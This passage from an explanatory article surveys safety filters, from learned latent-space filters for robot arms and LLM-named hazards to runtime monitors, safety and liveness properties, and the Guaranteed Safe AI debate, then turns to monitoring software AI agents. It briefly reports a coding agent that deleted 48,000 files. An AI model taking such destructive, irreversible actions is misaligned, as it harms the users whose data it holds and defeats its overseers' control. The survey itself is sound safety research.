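All the data-driven methods face a circular problem. To certify that a machine will stay out of a dangerous region, engineers need data on how it behaves near that region, but collecting the data means sending the machine there. For example, engineers can learn little about air currents near the ground from random flights high above it.

The usual approach is to start with a small safe set that engineers can justify from prior knowledge, collect data inside it, and expand it step by step. For example, engineers could first assume that the cart can brake at only 2 m/s², so it needs 25 m to stop from 10 m/s. If they then measure 5 m/s² in every test, the filter can let the cart get closer to the wall before braking.

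In a simulation described by Wabersich and colleagues, a drone had to learn to land near the ground. Engineers first recorded 60 seconds of flight at a safe height and fitted a model to the data. A predictive filter based on this model then prevented ground contact in all 240 training runs, though it was designed to do so with 90% probability. The filter worked because the model was also accurate at lower heights. A real drone gets extra lift close to the ground, which would not show up in data recorded higher up.

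Every expansion therefore depends on an assumption about how quickly the machine's behaviour can change between the states it has visited and the next ones. Suppose the available braking changes by at most 0.1 m/s² per metre of track. If the cart measures 5 m/s² at 12 m from the wall, at least 4 m/s² must be available at 2 m. This reasoning suited the fan experiment because the airflow grew stronger towards the floor and affected the drone before it was in danger. A patch of ice just in front of the wall would give no such warning. Wabersich and colleagues list finding a general procedure for safe data collection as an open problem in the field.

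## Can a filter learn hazards that nobody can write as a formula?

All the filters so far start from a failure set that engineers can write as a formula, such as d < 0 for the cart. Many physical accidents are easy to recognise but hard to write this way. A robot arm that picks up an open bag of sweets by the closed end will spill them. A formula for this hazard would need the position of every sweet, which the bag hides, and predicting the spill would need equations for how a soft bag folds. An arm that pulls a block out of a stack may touch and tilt the other blocks as long as they don't topple. Most people would stop an arm from carrying a cup of water over a laptop, even if it hits nothing.

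People can tell from a photograph whether there are sweets on the table, even though nobody can write that condition as a formula. One group of methods therefore learns the failure set from images that people have labelled. Another asks a language model which situations are dangerous and turns the answers into regions that the robot must not enter.

### Reachability analysis on camera images

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built a filter that works directly from camera images. They call it a latent safety filter, and it has four learned parts:

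1. An encoder compresses the images and the robot's joint readings into a list of numbers called the latent state, which replaces positions and speeds.
2. A predictor estimates the next latent state from the current one and the action. The encoder and predictor together form a world model, which learns from recordings of the robot.
3. A classifier ℓ gives each latent state a score. People label the recorded images, and training pushes the score to at least δ on safe images and to at most −δ on failures, where δ is a small positive number.
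4. A safety value function V comes from reinforcement learning on runs that the world model predicts. Researchers call this training "in imagination", because the real robot doesn't move.

The last step solves the reachability equation with the classifier's score as the margin:

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over a of E[V(z′)] },

where z is the latent state, a is the action and z′ is the predicted next latent state. Nakamura and his co-authors discount the equation in the same way as Fisac and colleagues. If the predictor gives several possible next states, the equation takes their average, so it does not protect against the worst case. At run time, the filter checks V at the predicted next latent state and switches to a learned safety policy if V is too low.

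V can warn of a failure well before the classifier detects it. In one simulated run, an arm hit two blocks hard enough to knock them over. V was already negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, while the classifier reported a failure at step 28, when they were lying down.

Like the other data-driven methods, this one needs data from the places to avoid, so the recordings have to include some failures.

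### From a simulated car to a bag of Skittles

Nakamura and colleagues first tested the method on a problem with a known solution. A simulated car drove at a fixed speed and had to steer around a circular obstacle. The filter received the car's heading and an image of the scene, and the world model learned from 2,000 runs with random steering. The filter classified 97.6% of states correctly, compared with 98.0% for a learned filter that received the car's exact position. In tests from 250 starting states where the car could avoid the obstacle, the first filter's safety policy succeeded in 240 and the other filter's policy in 246.

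When the recordings contained no right turns, the filter classified states as unsafe if only a right turn could prevent a collision. This error made the filter too cautious, but gaps in the data can also lead it to classify unsafe states as safe.

In a second simulation, a robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without toppling either. The unfiltered policy, which was trained with a penalty for toppling, knocked over a red block in 36% of 50 runs. With the latent filter, this fell to 20%, and the share of successful lifts rose from 64% to 80%. A competing filter that estimated the risk of a violation did worse. Even at its stricter setting, a block fell in 22% of runs, and the arm failed to finish the task in another 70%.

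The final test used a real robot arm and an open bag of Skittles. Nakamura and colleagues recorded 1,000 runs of random movement, 150 careful lifts and 150 spills, and labelled the images by hand. They also deliberately trained a bad policy on demonstrations in which a person lifted the bag by its closed end, with the opening sealed so nothing fell out. On open bags, this policy spilled Skittles in 11 of 15 runs, often most of the bag. With the filter, it spilled in 4 of 15, and three of those spills were of a single Skittle each. The filter did not hinder a well-trained policy.

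The same filter worked when a person steered the arm. It blocked a sharp upward pull on the closed end but only slowed the arm when the person moved the bag from side to side.

The filter still worked with Skittles bags of other colours and with a black cloth on the table, but it failed to prevent spills from bags of classic and peanut M&M's, which are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the encoder represented the new bags as similar to the Skittles bag, while the predictor had only learned how a Skittles bag moves. They give no formal guarantee for the filter, since errors in the world model, the classifier and V can add up.

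### Why a classifier makes a poor barrier function

The latent filter switches abruptly between the task policy and its safety policy, which can prevent the robot from finishing its task. A barrier function would allow smaller corrections, and V can serve as one in principle. But a classifier's score carries little information about distance. Suppose the cart's margin were +1 everywhere in front of the wall and −1 behind it. V would then be +1 throughout the safe set, whether the cart had 50 m to spare or 5 cm. The barrier condition would permit every action until the last safe moment, as a switching filter does.

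Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, trained a smoother margin from the same yes-or-no labels. They added a penalty that keeps the score's slope near a chosen value between safe and failed examples, so the score changes gradually from one to the other. They also proved a bound on how steep V can be:

L_V ≤ L_ℓ · max{ 1, (1 − β)/(1 − βL_f) }.

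L_V and L_ℓ are the steepest slopes of V and the margin, β is the discount factor, and L_f is the largest factor by which one step can multiply the distance between two states. A smooth margin therefore gives a smooth V if βL_f is below 1. With β = 0.99, one step can increase the distance between states by at most about 1%, a limit that a tipping block or a slipping bag could easily exceed.

A second problem is that the original method estimates V from the actions of the safety policy, which may never grasp the bag, so the estimates are poor for the actions that the task policy proposes. The new method trains V on equal amounts of data from both policies. At run time, the filter scores up to 7,600 candidate actions in about 10 milliseconds and picks the one closest to the proposal among those that satisfy the barrier condition.

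They tested the result on the Skittles task, with 20 runs from each of three starting positions.

| Filter | Spilled | Did not lift the bag | Lifted it safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switching filter | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Barrier filter, original margin | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Barrier filter, smooth margin | 0% | 20% | 80% |

In every run that would otherwise have ended in a spill, the switching filter made the arm stall. The smooth barrier filter instead steered the arm to a better grasp in many of these runs. Neither filter has a formal guarantee, because both rely on the same learned parts.

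### Hazards named by a language model

A latent filter needs examples of each hazard, so somebody has to cause the damage, for instance by spilling water on laptops, or find a substitute for real examples. Language models can name many everyday hazards without such examples. *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (Brunke, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4o to list the dangers for a robot arm and barrier functions to keep the arm away from them.

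Their system first builds a three-dimensional map of the scene from 50 to 200 colour-and-depth images and labels each object. It then asks the language model about one object and one spatial relation at a time, for example whether a cup of water may be above the laptop. If the answer is no, the software takes the map points that belong to the laptop, extends them upwards beyond the arm's reach and fits a smooth closed shape around them. In the simplest case this shape is an ellipsoid, and the barrier function is

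h = (x/a)² + (y/b)² + (z/c)² − 1,

where x, y and z give the gripper's position relative to the centre of the shape, and a, b and c are its half-widths. Inside the forbidden region h is negative. A quadratic program then corrects the commanded motion, as in other barrier filters.

The language model also determines whether the arm should be cautious near an object and whether it may tilt what it is holding. Caution means a smaller α in the barrier condition. In one demonstration, Brunke and colleagues used α(h) = h²/4 instead of h², which cuts the permitted rate of approach to a quarter. The rule against tilting is only a penalty in the quadratic program, so the arm can still tilt what it is holding if other constraints require it.

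Only the barrier step has a proof, which guarantees that the gripper stays out of the forbidden region if that region is in the right place and the arm follows its velocity commands. The list of dangers is a guess from the language model, and the objects' labels and positions are estimates from images.

Brunke and colleagues tested the guesses on a set of more than 50 known constraints. When they asked about each relation separately, the model found 99% of the true constraints, but only 60% of those it listed were true. When they asked for the whole list at once, it found 78%, and only 29% of those it listed were true. They adjusted the prompt until the results were accurate enough on validation data, so the model may do worse in unfamiliar homes. The filter doesn't protect the robot from hazards the model misses, and invented hazards make it more conservative.

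People steered the real arm through 40 trajectories with each method. When the arm held a cup of water near a laptop and books, it violated a constraint in 59% of time steps without a filter and in 42% with a filter designed only to avoid collisions. With the full filter, it violated no constraints in any of the 40 trajectories. The count covers only constraints that the system itself generated, so the results support the barrier step but don't show whether the language model missed any hazards.

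### Rules that change while the robot is running

People may also want to add a rule themselves. *From Words to Safety* (Feng, Zhang and Bansal, 2025) describes a filter for mobile robots that accepts instructions such as "be quiet around the bed". A language model translates each instruction into a fixed form with fields for the object, the distance to keep and the maximum speed. The robot can satisfy a vague instruction either by keeping its distance or by moving slowly. A predictive filter then simulates many random plans and uses the safest one as its fallback. The filter simulates only a short way ahead and might miss a safe plan, so it can't guarantee that a safe action will always remain, although a slow robot can usually stop.

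A latent filter can also take the rule as an input. In *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025), the user supplies an image of the situation to avoid, and the filter treats a state as a failure if its latent representation is similar enough to the image's. Any recorded image can serve as the forbidden one during training, so the user can later change the rule without retraining the filter. Conformal prediction sets the similarity threshold so that the system recognises a chosen share of failures. This calibration covers the similarity measure but not V, which may have its own errors.

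Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, use text instead of an image. Policies that follow written instructions sometimes ignore a safety rule in them, so a separate filter receives the rule and the camera images and estimates V for that rule. In simulated tasks such as wiping a table and stacking blocks, the filter reduced violations and partly generalized to rules outside its training data. Tabbara and colleagues also tested eleven vision-language models as replacements for the failure classifier. If such a model supplies the labels, even the definition of failure is a guess, whereas Brunke and colleagues enforce an explicit region that engineers can inspect.

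### Hazards that do not show in the image

An ordinary camera image contains no direct information about temperature. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025), Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy had a robot arm hold a pan of wax over a hotplate. The filter was supposed to lift the pan before the wax got hotter than 72°C. With both an ordinary camera and an infrared camera, it lifted the pan in all 20 trials. With the ordinary camera alone, it failed to lift it in 85% of trials.

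They measured how much of the uncertainty about safety each kind of image removes. Infrared images removed about 80% of it, and ordinary images only 22%. Measuring only overall accuracy would have hidden much of this difference. A classifier using ordinary images was right 87% of the time, but its accuracy averaged equally over the safe and unsafe classes was only 63%.

The robot may not need the infrared camera after training. Kim and his co-authors trained another world model that received only ordinary images but learned to predict both ordinary and infrared ones. Its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials, though often much earlier than necessary. It had apparently learned that lifting the pan reduces the heat, but it still could not estimate the wax's temperature well.

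In a second experiment, the failure was visible but hard to predict. The arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. The camera could show a spill, but it could not show beforehand whether the bottle was full. In more than half of 50 trials with a full bottle, the world model with only a camera predicted less than a 20% chance of a spill for the movement that caused one. With a touch sensor on the gripper, this happened only once.

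Kim and colleagues then used conformal prediction to set a stricter threshold for each model, aiming to let through 12% of spills. Both filters let through 14% of pours from a full bottle. With an empty bottle, where pouring is harmless, the filter with a touch sensor allowed 60% of pours and the one with only a camera allowed 18%. Calibration made the camera-only filter about as safe as the other, but left it blocking most harmless pours.

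### Predictions outside the training data

World models can also make impossible predictions. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, describe a simulated car about to enter a forbidden region that is missing from the training data. The world model predicts that the car will suddenly jump to a safe place, so V is high and the filter lets the car continue.

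To fix this, they treat uncertain predictions as failures. They train several predictors on the same data and measure how much they disagree about the next latent state. Conformal prediction sets a threshold that familiar situations rarely exceed. The failure set contains the labelled failures and every transition above the threshold, and solving the reachability equation gives actions that avoid both.

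Seo and colleagues tested this with a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three while the top block stayed on the bottom one. Across 1,000 starting positions, the policy failed in 41% of runs without a filter, 30% with the original latent filter and 20% with the new one. The share of unfinished runs rose from 1% to 8%. When they replayed 50 recorded failures on a real arm playing Jenga, the new filter also prevented more collapses than the original.

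Disagreement is an imperfect warning, since predictors trained on the same data can all make the same mistake. In *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026), a simulated car crossed a slippery patch that made it 1.5 times faster than in the training data, and the disagreement score barely changed before the car hit an obstacle.

After each step, Cao and Bansal's filter measures its prediction error by comparing the predicted latent state with the one that the encoder derives from the new image. Recent errors determine the radius of a ball around the next prediction, and the filter uses the lowest V it can find within that ball. Larger errors therefore make the filter more cautious.

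The filter adjusts the radius as the robot moves. In the experiments, the target was for about one error in five to exceed the radius. The filter keeps a tolerance that starts at 0.2, rises by 0.01 after each error inside the radius and falls by 0.04 after each error outside it. A lower tolerance gives a larger radius. Four rises cancel one fall, so the tolerance stays steady on average when one error in five is outside the radius. A separate upper limit on the radius keeps the ball from growing so large that it contains mostly meaningless latent states.

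Using recorded successes and failures, they compared four filters in 480 runs on a real arm that tipped a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. All four prevented many failures under familiar conditions. When the images reached the world model ten steps late, the new filter prevented twice as many failures as the best of the others. In a simulation of an arm carrying a globe past a vase, the filter of Seo and colleagues had the fewest failures under altered conditions, but it often stalled.

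The new filter can react only after an error has appeared, so it offers little protection if the first large error is the accident itself. Cao and Bansal prove a statistical limit on how often errors exceed the radius, but this does not guarantee safety.

### When safe and unsafe cases look alike to the encoder

Better predictions cannot help if the encoder has discarded the information needed to detect a hazard. Suppose a ball rolls through a maze and the encoder gives the same latent state whether or not a block is in its path. A filter that receives only this latent state must treat both cases alike. If it rejects a push that would send the ball into the block, it also rejects the same push when the path is clear.

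Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, turned this into a number that engineers can calculate from recorded data. They sort the recorded transitions into cells so that each cell contains similar latent states and similar actions. The overlap is the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains an unsafe one. If cell j contains a_j safe and b_j unsafe transitions, then

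overlap = (sum of a_j over cells with b_j ≥ 1) / (sum of a_j over all cells).

They prove that any filter that makes one decision per cell and accepts none of the recorded unsafe transitions must refuse at least this share of the safe ones. Such a filter has to refuse every cell that contains an unsafe transition, along with all the safe transitions in that cell. A filter that refuses exactly these cells reaches the minimum.

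For example, suppose two encoders sort the same 100 safe and 10 unsafe transitions into three cells each.

| Cell | Encoder A: safe | Encoder A: unsafe | Encoder B: safe | Encoder B: unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| 2 | 35 | 5 | 15 | 2 |
| 3 | 25 | 5 | 5 | 8 |

With either encoder, the filter must refuse cells 2 and 3. These cells contain 60 of the 100 safe transitions under encoder A, so the overlap is 60%, but only 20 under encoder B, so the overlap is 20%.

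Mootz and colleagues compared three encoders in a simulated maze. Sensors gave the ball's position and velocity, but a block at a random place in the maze appeared only in the camera images. The first encoder came from an ordinary world model, and the second came from a world model that also learned to predict the safety labels. The third was a separate network trained on the labels alone, while the planner still used the ordinary world model. For each encoder, they trained a classifier and used conformal prediction to limit the share of unsafe actions it accepted to about 2%.

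| Encoder | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Accepted share of hazards caused by the block | Reachable goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary world model | 96–97% | 30% | 15% | 39% |
| World model with safety labels | 94–96% | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| Separate safety encoder | 44–46% | 16% | 3% | 72% |

Without a filter, the planner also reached 72% of the reachable goals, but 37% of all runs ended in contact with a wall and 11% in contact with the block. The separate encoder reduced these figures to 6% and 1%. The other two filters had even fewer wall contacts, mostly because they stopped the ball before it had moved far.

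All three filters accepted about 2% of unsafe actions overall, as intended. But the filter on the ordinary world model accepted 15% of the actions that the block made unsafe, which didn't show in the overall rate because the filter performed well near walls. Mootz and colleagues confirmed the cause with 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, which made the same push safe in one scene and unsafe in the other. The filter on the ordinary world model made the same decision for both scenes in every pair, while the filter on the separate encoder was correct for both scenes in 86% of pairs.

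The overlap depends on the size of the cells. With twice as many cells for the latent states, it fell to 84–86% for the ordinary world model and 37% for the separate encoder, and it would be zero if every transition had its own cell. Overlaps should therefore be compared only at the same cell size. A trained classifier can also distinguish cases within a cell, which is why the first filter refused 30% of safe actions instead of 96%. The results come from one maze and one world model. The 2% limit holds only for random actions like those in the recordings, and Kushwaha and Biron's margin has the same weakness.

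## Which hazards cannot be written as a set of physical states?

All the filters described so far, including the learned ones, keep a machine out of a set of states. Collisions and spills fit this form, even when nobody can write the set as a formula. Other harms fit it less well or not at all.

A household robot that carries things, sees what is in each room and talks to the people there could tip hot oil onto somebody's foot, which is a physical state that a filter can exclude. Other hazards cannot be written as a set of physical states. The robot could touch a plate after handling raw chicken, fail to call for help when a resident falls, tell a visitor what is in the medicine cabinet, or give bad advice. Computer scientists have worked out which rules against such behavior a run-time check can enforce, mostly for computer security.

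### Rules about the past

The robot must not touch a plate if its gripper has touched raw meat since its last wash. As with the water tank's valve, engineers can add this history to the state, here with a single bit that becomes 1 when the gripper touches raw meat and 0 when the robot washes the gripper. The failure set then contains every state in which the bit is 1 and the gripper is touching a plate.

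*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) gives the example of a program that may not send messages once it has read a file. A monitor can enforce this rule with two memory states, one for before the first read and one for after it. A rule that a number must always equal the sum of all its earlier values needs more memory, because the monitor has to store a total that can grow without limit. Schneider saw no sign that practical security rules need much memory.

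Identifying the relevant events can be harder than recording them. A program may have many ways to send a message, and the rule covers only those the engineers listed. Similarly, the robot's bit stays at 0 if the gripper picks up a cloth that somebody used to wipe the chopping board.

### Failing to act

A rule that a robot must eventually call for help after a resident falls is not a safety rule, because it is never too late to obey it. The same is true of a rule that a robot arm must eventually pick up a box.

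Alpern and Schneider made this difference precise in *Defining Liveness* (1985). They describe a run as an infinite sequence of states and a property P as a set of runs.

- P is a safety property if every run outside P has a finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into P.
- P is a liveness property if every finite beginning α has some continuation β such that the whole run αβ is in P.

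"Never touch a plate with a dirty gripper" is a safety property, and "eventually call for help" is a liveness property. Many rules combine the two. "Hold the resident's arm on the stairs until they reach the landing" requires that the robot never let go before then, which is a safety property, and that the resident eventually get there, which is a liveness property.

Alpern and Schneider proved that every property P is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Let S be the smallest safety property that contains P, and let L contain all runs except those that are in S but not in P. Then the runs in both S and L are exactly those in P. To see that L is a liveness property, suppose that some finite beginning had no continuation in L. All its continuations would be in S but not in P, so removing them from S would leave a smaller safety property that still contains P, which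 is impossible because S is the smallest.

A deadline turns the liveness rule into a safety rule. If the robot must call within 60 seconds of a fall and does not, it breaks the rule when the 60 seconds run out, and nothing it does later can undo that. Adding a timer to the state gives a failure set.

### What a monitor can enforce

Schneider analysed monitors that watch a program and terminate it when it is about to break a rule. Such a monitor observes only one run, has no information about the future, and must reject a bad run after finitely many steps. It can therefore enforce only safety properties, and not all of them. Schneider's counterexample is a rule that nobody may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource, which termination cannot enforce because time keeps passing after the program stops. Termination does work if the limit counts the program's own steps instead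 of seconds.

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), studied monitors that can also hold actions back and insert new ones. Such monitors can enforce some liveness properties. For example, if every program that does anything must eventually record an audit, the monitor can hold back all the program's actions until the audit appears and then release them together. The method works for what they call renewal properties, where an infinite run is acceptable exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings are acceptable.

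An editing monitor that holds back actions fails when those actions have to affect the outside world before the program can continue. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor can't wait for the reply to an email before deciding whether to send it. Most of what a household robot does is like this. Suppose it must eventually switch off every hob that it switches on. The monitor would hold back the command to switch a hob on until the command to switch it off arrived, then release both, so the food would stay raw. With two hobs, the robot might always switch one on before switching the other off. Its commands would then never leave both hobs off at once, so the monitor would never release anything, although the robot was obeying the rule.

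Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, gives the exact conditions under which a check on irreversible actions can enforce a rule without interfering in any run that obeys it. This is possible if and only if the rule is a safety property and the check's memory can distinguish the beginnings of runs that are still acceptable from those that are not.

### Why a physical filter has to predict

In Ray's theory, blocking an action is always safe because a blocked action, such as an unsent email, has no effect. A physical machine has no such neutral option. The cart keeps rolling when its motors stop, and a robot that freezes while lifting a resident out of a chair may drop them. Basin and co-authors (2012) refined Schneider's theory by separating the events a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. A monitor can only observe gravity, the passage of time and other people's movements.

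A safety filter therefore needs a model, so that it can act before a failure becomes unavoidable. Schneider excluded mechanisms that predict the future and left open how much more they could enforce. The rule about calling for help shows one thing prediction adds. Suppose a call takes up to 10 seconds to connect. States in which the robot has not yet called are then in the maximal safe set only until 50 seconds after the fall. A filter can wait until then and place the call itself if the robot has not. A monitor that can only halt the robot cannot enforce this rule, because halting the robot would prevent it from calling.

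The filter's guarantee holds only if the robot detects the fall and the telephone network works. If there were no limit on how long the network could be down, no safe set would exist, and no filter could enforce the deadline.

Filters can also enforce some liveness rules by replacing them with stricter ones. Schneider notes that any mechanism that enforces a stricter rule also enforces the looser one. For example, a robot that always calls within 60 seconds satisfies the rule that it must eventually call. However, someone has to choose the time limit, and the filter also prevents runs in which the robot would have called after 61 seconds.

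### Rules that compare different runs

Suppose a visitor asks the robot how the owner is, and the robot answers, "Fine." This answer reveals something about the medicine cabinet if the robot would have answered differently had the cabinet contained something else. For example, if the robot says "fine" only when the cabinet is empty, the answer reveals that it is empty. A recording of this one conversation cannot show whether the answer revealed anything.

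*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) develops a theory of rules that depend on all of a system's possible runs together. An ordinary property is a set of acceptable runs, and a system satisfies it if each of its possible runs is in the set. A hyperproperty is a set of acceptable *sets* of runs, and a system satisfies it if the set of all its possible runs is one of them. All the rules about information leaks that Clarkson and Schneider examined were hyperproperties. The usual temporal logics describe one run at a time and cannot express many of these rules, so *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*, by Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues, adds ways to refer to several runs at once.

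Filtering can even cause an information leak. Removing runs from a system never breaks a safety property, because the remaining runs were already acceptable, but Clarkson and Schneider show that it can break a hyperproperty. If a robot answers "yes" or "no" at random when a stranger asks whether the owner is away, the stranger learns nothing. If a filter blocks every false answer, the robot's answer reveals whether the owner is away.

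Some rules that compare runs reduce to ordinary safety properties. For example, a rule might say that two runs that look the same to a visitor at the start must keep looking the same, whatever the cabinet contains. Two finite runs are enough to show a violation. Clarkson and Schneider proved that if k finite runs are always enough to show a violation, the rule is equivalent to a safety property of k copies of the system running side by side. In this example k = 2, so the state is a pair (x, x′), and the failure set contains the pairs in which the visitor would notice a difference.

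This gives engineers a set of states again, but one of the two robots exists only in simulation. The number of variables also doubles, which soon makes a grid too large.

The definition of a run also matters. Suppose the robot reveals one digit of a four-digit alarm code in each of four conversations. If each conversation is a separate run, the violation only shows across all four runs. If the robot remembers all its conversations, they form one long run, and a record of the digits already revealed is enough to prevent the fourth disclosure. Memory cannot help with the medicine cabinet question, because the conversation in which the cabinet had different contents never took place.

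Unequal treatment raises both kinds of problem. We must compare two runs to tell whether the robot would have helped a resident sooner if they had spoken with a different accent. A limit on the difference between two groups' average waits applies to all runs taken together. Clarkson and Schneider discuss a similar rule, that the average response time over all runs must be under one second. No finite set of slow responses proves a violation, because enough fast ones could still bring the average below one second.

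Engineers can again choose a stricter safety rule. One rule could forbid the robot from discussing anything with visitors once it has opened the cabinet, as in Schneider's rule about reading files. Another could require it to serve requests in the order they arrive, which Alpern and Schneider list as a safety property. The first rule blocks many harmless conversations. The second removes one source of unequal waits but doesn't help if the robot understands some accents better than others.

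### Harm through beliefs, choices and slow change

Suppose the robot wrongly tells a resident that two medicines are safe to take together. The robot only produces sound. The harm occurs if the resident believes the advice and later takes both.

A filter based on reachability analysis could treat the resident's response as a disturbance. If the filter allows for every possible response, no state is safe, because the resident could hurt themselves after anything the robot says, or even if it says nothing. If the designers assume that the resident responds sensibly, the guarantee excludes people who trust the robot too much, and those are the people bad advice endangers. A statistical model of how people respond might do better, but it would have to be accurate for this resident, and each conversation can change how much the resident trusts the robot.

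Deception also depends on what words mean, so enforcing a rule against false statements requires comparing a sentence's meaning with the facts. Ray notes that conditions of this kind, such as whether an email contains personal data, need a judge that will sometimes be wrong. Even a perfect check for falsehood would miss statements that are true but misleading. If a robot turns the key while the door is ajar and then says "I turned the key", the resident may believe that the door is locked.

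Other harms build up slowly. A robot that fetches everything may leave a resident weaker after a year, although no single errand does noticeable damage. If the harm depended only on the number of errands, a filter could count them and enforce a limit. But a resident's strength also depends on illness, diet and exercise, which the filter would have to predict over months instead of seconds. Some harms depend on many machines at once. If thousands of robots wash detergent into the same river, each robot's filter controls only a tiny part of the pollution.

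### If all harm is physical, must some set of states capture it?

One can object that all these harms are ultimately physical. A visitor who learns a secret has a changed brain, and a resident who follows bad advice has two drugs in their blood. So some set of physical states must contain every harm, and a filter could in principle keep the world out of that set.

The objection is right that such a set exists if every harm makes some physical difference. It also gives engineers a useful reason to look for a measurable outcome behind a vague rule. But a filter can use the set only if engineers can specify it, the robot can observe where it is relative to the set, and the model can predict an approaching failure while the robot can still prevent it.

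| Harm | Can engineers specify it? | Can the robot observe it? | Can a model predict it in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot oil lands on a foot | Yes, from positions and tilt | Usually, with cameras | Yes |
| A dirty gripper touches a plate | Yes, with one bit of memory | Only if it recognises every contact with raw meat | Yes |
| Nobody calls within 60 s of a fall | Yes, with a timer | Only if it notices the fall | Yes, if the network works |
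| A visitor learns a secret | By comparing runs, or through a stricter rule | It cannot see what the visitor has inferred | Only with a model of the visitor |
| A resident acts on bad advice | The drug combination, yes; "bad advice" in general, no | Often not | Only with a model of the resident's choices |
| A resident slowly loses strength | Only with an arbitrary threshold | Through tests over months | Not reliably |

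The advice about medicines shows why timing matters. Engineers can easily specify the outcome to avoid, a resident who has taken both drugs. But the resident may take them in another room an hour later, when the robot can no longer intervene. The filter may therefore have to judge the sentence before the robot says it, much as the cart's filter has to brake before the wall. A practical filter would use a narrower rule, such as letting the robot give information about medicines only by reading the pharmacist's label aloud. This is easier to enforce but also blocks a lot of good advice.

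A failure set containing every state in which somebody gets hurt would also be too large. Residents can stub their toes or fall ill whatever the robot does, so a worst-case calculation would find no safe set. The filter needs to count only the harms that the robot *causes*. On the usual counterfactual account, the robot causes a harm if the harm would not have happened had the robot acted differently. This is another comparison between runs, so the current physical state does not determine whether the robot caused a harm.

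### The dispute over formal specifications of harm

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) aims to extend formal guarantees to AI systems in general. Its framework has three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings; a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which shows that the system meets the specification according to the model. These parts correspond closely to a safety filter's dynamics model, its failure set and the proof that its safe set is invariant.

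In their framework, Dalrymple and colleagues use "safety" for the most important requirements of any kind, not only for safety properties as Alpern and Schneider define them. They also accept guarantees weaker than a proof, such as an upper limit on the probability of harm.

Dalrymple and colleagues mainly argue that testing cannot provide enough confidence. A million safe miles are weak evidence of an automated car's future safety if other drivers become more aggressive around such cars as they get used to them. They also cite bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and failures fell to less than 0.4% per decade after engineers developed better theory.

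One of their example specifications is that an AI system never takes an action that may plausibly cause harm to a human. They concede that neither harm nor causation is easy to formalise in general, although philosophers and computer scientists have proposed definitions. They suggest defining harm separately for particular settings, or using several specifications at once, some of them learned. The world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where possible, include too much rather than too little.

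Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that this only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the world model matches the real world well enough. Hatfield-Dodds would rather put the effort directly into threat modelling, or working out how a system could do damage.

Andrew Dickson points out in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that nobody can prove that today's drones will never crash, or that a DNA synthesis machine cannot make smallpox, although such proofs would be very valuable. He argues that this is because formal verification needs a complete set of rules to reason from, and physics, chemistry and biology have nothing close to one.

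Yun and colleagues prove that their filtered drone stays below its ceiling, but the proof assumes that the drone follows its equations exactly. They have no proof that a real drone does so, which is the gap that Hatfield-Dodds describes.

One of the framework's proponents answered both critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. One commenter on that post called the idea of specifying and verifying non-trivial safety properties "risible", while supporting run-time monitoring. Another found much of the programme immature but thought enough of it could be saved to be useful, especially for securing software.

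The critics' objection is more serious for some hazards than for others. For a robot carrying hot oil, engineers can measure how far the real arm deviates from the model and add a margin. They may get the margin wrong, but they know what to measure. For advice, nobody has a comparable limit on how far a resident's response can deviate from a model of it, so engineers cannot calculate a margin. Better theorem provers would not change this, because checking a proof does not show that the specification includes the right harms.

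Two papers from 2026 pursue narrower guarantees for AI agents that act through software. Ray regards existing run-time checks for such agents as examples of the guaranteed-safe programme, but uses "certified" in only two senses: either a rule holds provided that an outside source correctly judges each of its conditions, or the risk stays below a limit under stated statistical assumptions. Ray explicitly excludes "universal semantic safety". Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*, describe the agent's situation with a short list of yes-or-no facts chosen by engineers. Their guarantee requires this list to contain everything relevant to what happens next. Records of past behaviour can reveal that a fact is missing but cannot prove that the list is complete.

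## Can the same method guard software agents?

Many language models now work as software agents. The model reads a request and chooses a tool call, which is an instruction to other software, such as to read a file or send an email. It then reads the result and chooses the next call. Some calls cannot be undone. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *'I broke something'* that a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds.

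A safety filter could check each call an agent makes before the software carries it out, but the methods for robots don't transfer directly. No equations of motion describe how a file system or a bank will respond. The agent's state is the whole transcript of its work so far, which keeps growing and almost never repeats. Developers also replace the model every few months, which makes proofs about the old one obsolete. In other ways, software agents are easier to guard than robots, because blocking a call usually does no harm and agents routinely log every call and its result.

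Baheri and Wei use these logs to build a filter that limits the probability of irreversible harm during a task, whichever model the agent uses.

### Reducing a transcript to a few facts

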